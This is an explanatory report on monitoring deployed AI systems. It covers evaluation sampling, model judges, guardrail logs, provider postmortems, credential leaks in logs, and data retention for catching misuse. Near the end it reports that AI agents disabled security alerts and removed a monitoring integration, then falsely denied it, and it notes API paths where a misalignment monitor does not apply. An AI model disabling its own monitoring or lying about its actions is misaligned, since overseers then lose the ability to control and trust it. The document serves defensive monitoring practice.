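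Staff can read a random sample of conversations. If 2% of answers are wrong, a sample of 100 answers contains two wrong ones on average and has a 13% chance of containing none (0.98¹⁰⁰). Random samples are therefore good for estimating how often common errors occur, but nearly useless for finding rare ones. Staff find more errors by reading only flagged or low-rated conversations, but they can't tell from these how common errors are overall.

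User feedback is easy to collect, but it measures satisfaction rather than accuracy. The customer who was promised 60 days would probably have rated that answer highly. Some indirect signs may be more useful, such as a customer repeating a question or asking to speak to a person.

A fixed set of test questions with known answers can catch errors that please customers. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 questions, few enough to run after every change. In one of Commey's tests, adding general rules to the prompt cut the number of passing document-based answers from 26 of 30 to 9. The model was small and old, but a developer could easily make the same change to a real application and expect it to help. Commey also advises testing retrieval separately from the answer, by recording which document each question needs. A question about the return period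 would have exposed the shop's old index on 1 November if someone had updated the expected answer.

The last method is to use a language model as a judge. The deployer gives it a reply and a rubric, a written description of what counts as a failure, and it returns a verdict. Commey puts the cost at roughly $10 to $50 per thousand replies, compared with more than $1,000 for human reviewers. The deployer can therefore have far more traffic judged than staff could read, but staff still have to deal with the replies it flags.

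### When evaluators cry wolf

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 model judges used at MagicSchool, whose products serve millions of teachers and students. After a reply has been sent, the judges check it for failures such as factual errors, excessive praise or mishandling a student in crisis. Analysts use the flags to decide what to fix. A separate system handles moderation in real time.

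Over six months, the company's judge models made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined those failures and confirmed only 6% of them. The second model could also be wrong, but reviewing flags that are so rarely confirmed is a poor use of an analyst's time. In one incident, a vendor upgraded a judge model, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. It took an investigation to establish that the products hadn't become less accurate.

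MagicSchool made three changes:

- **Repeated judging.** The same judge evaluates a reply up to five times, and the reply fails only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so most replies need only about one call.
- **A different model for each task.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics.
- **Softer rubrics.** Many now require a clear failure, or one that affects most of the reply. The old rubric for excessive praise flagged any reply with three phrases of praise close together, even if it also gave the student specific corrections.

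Requiring several runs of a judge to agree before failing a reply reduces false alarms but misses more bad replies. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 10% of good replies and correctly fails 90% of bad ones, and each run is independent. If all three of three runs must fail a reply, the judge wrongly fails 0.1% of good replies (0.1³) but catches 73% of bad ones (0.9³). Real runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so both effects are likely to be smaller.

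Rohlfs and colleagues used 2,482 invented edge cases to measure false alarms and 570 deliberately severe failures to measure missed failures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the edge cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (49%) |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% |

The judges now produce about one false alarm for each real failure, down from about 166. The exact new figure is uncertain because the paper's text counts 20 flags for incomplete replies as false alarms, while a note to one of its tables counts them as real failures. Counting them as real failures would raise the share of correct flags to about 72%.

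The results on live traffic may also be worse, because Rohlfs and colleagues chose the final settings using the same edge cases they used to measure the improvement. They also did not measure how many moderate failures the stricter rules miss. They warn that requiring a unanimous verdict would be wrong for a guardrail that protects users directly, because any failure it missed would reach a user.

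Five more judges, meant to check whether a reply had followed all its instructions, never became accurate enough to use. The best versions still flagged between 2% and 21% of the edge cases. MagicSchool concluded that it should choose the most important instructions and build a judge for each. A shop would build one judge for the return period and another for promises of compensation. Each would need the current policy in its prompt, because without it a judge can't detect an error in a reply like "You have 60 days".

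### Using the records to improve the system

Guardrail logs can help a deployer choose a better threshold if they include every message's score as well as the verdict. With the scores of 10,000 harmless messages, for example, the deployer can calculate how many each threshold would have flagged, without running the guardrail again. Staff should also label some messages that scored just below the current threshold. Otherwise they will find the guardrail's false alarms but not the harmful messages it missed, and every review will seem to support raising the threshold.

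A new guardrail can run on live traffic without the power to block anything, which engineers call shadow testing. Anthropic measured the refusal rate of its final classifier system in this way. Suppose a shop runs a new guardrail beside its current one on 100,000 messages:

| | Current guardrail flags | Current guardrail allows |
|---|---|---|
| New guardrail flags | 60 | 140 |
| New guardrail allows | 20 | 99,780 |

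To compare the two, staff need to read only the 160 messages on which they disagree. If 10 of the 140 and 5 of the 20 are harmful, switching would catch five more harmful messages and add 115 false alarms. The shop can then decide whether that trade-off is worth it before the change affects any customer.

The test can't reveal harmful messages that both guardrails allow. It also can't show how attackers would adapt to the new guardrail, because they never see it block anything. A deployer still needs to attack the new guardrail before relying on it.

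Retraining a router is harder because the log contains only the answer from the model that the router chose. If the router always sends questions about returns to the small model, the log can't show whether the strong model would have done better. The deployer can fill this gap by running a random sample of queries through both models. With the earlier prices of 1 and 10, and 30% of queries going to the strong model, doing this for 2% of traffic adds:

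0.02 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.146

That is about 4% of the average cost of 3.7 per query. A person or a model then has to decide which answers were right. If a model does it and tends to score longer answers higher, the retrained router will send more queries to the wordier model, and the judge will score the change as an improvement. People should therefore label part of the sample.

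## Why do monitored systems still fail unnoticed?

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how some of Claude's answers began to get worse in August 2025. Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and small trial releases in place, but it did not deploy a fix for the first fault until 4 September, 30 days after the fault appeared.

### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

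| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 4 to 12 September |

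The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load-balancing change that accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below four in a million on Google's cloud, so two companies using the same model could disagree in good faith about whether it had got worse.

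Repeat requests usually reached the same wrong servers because Anthropic's routing is "sticky," meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that answered the first one. Many services do this to reuse that server's prompt cache. Suppose 100 people each send 50 messages, and 2% of all the messages go to a bad server whether or not routing is sticky. If the system picks a server afresh for each message, about 64 people get at least one bad answer, and most of them get only one or two. If routing is completely sticky, two people get 50 bad answers each and the other 98 get none.

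The third bug was the hardest to find. The software chooses each token from the most probable candidates, and on one type of chip Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find them that occasionally returned completely wrong results. A patch from December 2024 hid this fault until August, when engineers removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so replaying a request, which solved the kettle case, would have been unreliable here.

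### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent may write a faulty line, notice the error and correct it. The agent then passes a test that scores only the finished program, even though a user finds the agent slower and clumsier than before.

Anthropic also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose the right servers answer 90% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 70%. With 0.8% of requests going astray, the overall score drops by 0.16 points:

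0.008 × 20 = 0.16

Scores on a 1,000-question test can vary by nearly two points by chance, so a smaller drop would go unnoticed. When 16% of requests are affected, the drop is 3.2 points, which the test would probably reveal, but only if its questions went through the same load balancer as customers' requests. Anthropic was not yet running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

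Its privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to a load-balancing change that looked ordinary.

Anthropic has since built evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and it committed to running quality tests continuously in production. It added a release test for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

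### The same problem in 2026

Seven months later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic could explain it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in March and April 2026. This time the API was working normally, and the faults were in the software around the model.

The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

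The second was a bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn. As Claude gradually lost the record of its reasons, it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

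The third was a line in the system prompt, added on 16 April, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers then removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it.

In both 2025 and 2026, user reports led Anthropic to faults that its own tests had missed. In 2026, part of the reason was that many staff were using a different version of the program from the public. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce internally, and it appeared only in idle sessions, which automated tests rarely include. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the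 public version and that it will run broad tests on each model for every change to the system prompt.

Users also lose trust when diagnosis is slow. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. But a provider can't treat every complaint as proof of a fault, because some users will always get poor results for a while from a model that hasn't changed.

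OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, shows how to make user complaints more useful for finding faults. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither OpenAI's own use of Codex nor its headline metrics had shown any immediate sign of the decline that users described. OpenAI moved all its staff to the public setup and changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. They found no single large fault, but some older machines performed slightly worse, and a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

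That investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, explains that a security measure in Codex removed settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Programs that Codex ran for some users then fell back to slower libraries without an error message. In Fitch's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71 seconds. The settings were removed before logging started, so no log recorded the removal. The fault shipped on 1 October 2025, and Fitch reported the cause in January 2026. This is Fitch's own account, though the release notes for the fix credit Fitch's investigation.

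### Wrong answers that count as successes

Some routing faults are easy to notice. In one incident OpenAI describes, a configuration change stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, so logins failed and errors rose across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. But if a request reaches the wrong model and gets a fluent answer, the software records a success.

According to *August 26 Update*, a subscriber's post on OpenAI's forum, the company acknowledged that about 3% of turns on ChatGPT's Pro and Thinking settings had unintentionally gone to the much weaker GPT-5.5-mini in August 2026. Users had worked this out from technical data sent with the replies. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), one user describes a 23 August request for GPT-5.6 Thinking that went to GPT-5.5-mini, with no notice of a usage limit or a switch. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026),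 another user found that the interface still labelled such replies "5.6 Sol".

A deployer whose traces record both model names can run the same comparison. If a fault affected 3% of requests, about 30 of every 1,000 would show a mismatch. But the comparison would probably have missed Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, because the wrong servers presumably also ran Sonnet 4.

Deployers have even less information when a provider changes how a model behaves without changing its name. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew soon after launch, is an extreme case. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods the safeguard could use, which included modifying the prompt. In that case, a deployer's log would have contained the prompt the application sent, not the one the model received.

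The deployer's best defence is to run its fixed test questions every day, not only after its own changes, and to send them through the same gateway as its customers' messages. If the score falls while the deployer's prompts, documents and settings stay the same, the provider is the likely cause. If the score is normally 90%, a set of 200 questions would usually reveal a ten-point drop but not a two-point drop.

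### Looking behind the average

OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice on the company's status page, warns that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. The overall success rate on a deployer's dashboard can likewise hide a failure that affects few customers. If an assistant fails completely for the 1% of customers who write in Welsh, that rate drops only from, say, 98% to about 97%.

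Splitting the results by language, model, server region and software version reveals faults that affect only one group, but it also produces more false alarms. If a deployer watches 200 groups and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, staff will get two a day on average. Requiring an alarm on two consecutive days cuts that to about one every 50 days, if the days are independent, but delays the discovery of a real fault by a day.

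For faults like sticky routing, counting bad outcomes per customer is more useful than counting them per request. In the earlier example, the average was identical, but a list of the customers with the most failures would have put the two unlucky people at the top.

### Secrets in the records

More detailed records make faults easier to find, but they also give attackers more to steal. On 18 March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its gateway had been writing secrets into its logs.

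Each request to the LiteLLM gateway carries headers, including an authorisation header that may contain an API key. LiteLLM keeps these headers in memory while it handles the request and is not designed to log them, but it does log the result of each guardrail. If a deployer's custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of a short verdict, LiteLLM logged all of it, including the key in plain text. Administrators could then find the key in the spending logs, and anyone with access to the tracing system could find it in the traces.

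LiteLLM rated the severity as high and listed the duration as unknown. The bug did not let outsiders in or change any answers, so no metric would have changed. LiteLLM told deployers to upgrade, replace any keys that might have been logged and restrict who could read the logs. Anyone who upgraded six days later without pinning a version risked installing the March malware.

Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* describes a similar bug in an observability product. Braintrust's add-on for LiteLLM copied the settings of each model call into the trace. If an application passed its provider key as one of those settings, Braintrust stored the key. The add-on did not record keys that LiteLLM read from the machine's environment. Upgrading stops the add-on from recording more keys but does not delete those in old traces, so the deployer has to replace the recorded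 keys.

The repaired add-on records only settings on a list known to be safe. This is better than removing a list of known secrets, because new kinds of credentials are left out by default. However, it also leaves out harmless new settings that an investigator may later need. A deployer can check its own records by sending a request with a fake key and searching every log and trace for that key.

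### Keeping prompts to catch misuse

Providers face a larger version of this problem. Many business customers have zero-retention terms, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after answering. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep both for at least 30 days.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that checking each exchange and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. An attacker might ask for a network scanner in one session, a password tester in another and a way to erase log entries in a third, and each request could pass as ordinary security work. Stolen customer credentials are also hard to detect without earlier traffic for comparison. Anthropic says it doesn't train on business customers' data without explicit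 permission. The argument for keeping records is plausible, but the announcement gives no figures for how much misuse the 30-day retention window has revealed.

Many customers accepted the purpose of Anthropic's data retention requirement but found it difficult to work with. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports objections that it made Anthropic's most capable models hard to use with sensitive information. Customers told Anthropic that letting another company hold their data means notifying their own customers and changing contracts. Some also could not let Anthropic's staff review flagged conversations, because rules restrict who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

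At the start of September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of this traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. As The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out, Anthropic still requires monitoring, but customers control where the data is stored.

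Sending flags to the customer should work well when an outsider has stolen a company's key, because the company wants to catch the thief. It is weaker when the customer is misusing the model, since that same customer receives the flags. However, Anthropic keeps its real-time classifiers and its power to enforce its rules.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy page, which now includes Fable 5.2, still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days. Eligible customers can use zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready. For those customers, Anthropic is temporarily giving up the stored records it considers necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

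OpenAI is trying to monitor for misuse without retaining conversations. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company began testing a system in August that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The signal reveals less than a stored conversation would, but this also makes it harder for a reviewer to recognise a false alarm.

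### Who may change the monitoring?

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team and that another had removed a monitoring integration and then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An agent that can edit a program can often edit the program's monitoring code too. A deployer should keep monitoring rules and alert settings in an account that the agent's credentials can't change. A person responsible for security should approve each change to them, separately from the routine permission prompts that people tend to accept. No single account should be able to remove this approval step, because the attacker who hijacked LiteLLM's releases in October used the owner's token to remove an approval step.

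Staff still need a way to switch off a broken check in the middle of the night. An override can serve this purpose if it expires after an hour, records who used it and notifies someone else.

Developers can reduce monitoring without changing a monitoring setting. OpenAI offers developers a monitor for misaligned behaviour by agents. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it covers requests to the company's Responses API, though for some of them it can only send an alert and can't stop the conversation. It does not cover the Chat Completions API, where only other safety checks apply. A developer who moves an agent from the Responses API to the Chat Completions API to fix a compatibility problem would lose the monitor, and the agent would keep working normally.

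A deployer can detect such losses by regularly sending a harmless test message that should trigger an alert. A separate system, which the agents can't reach, sends the message and calls a staff member if the alert doesn't arrive within a few minutes.
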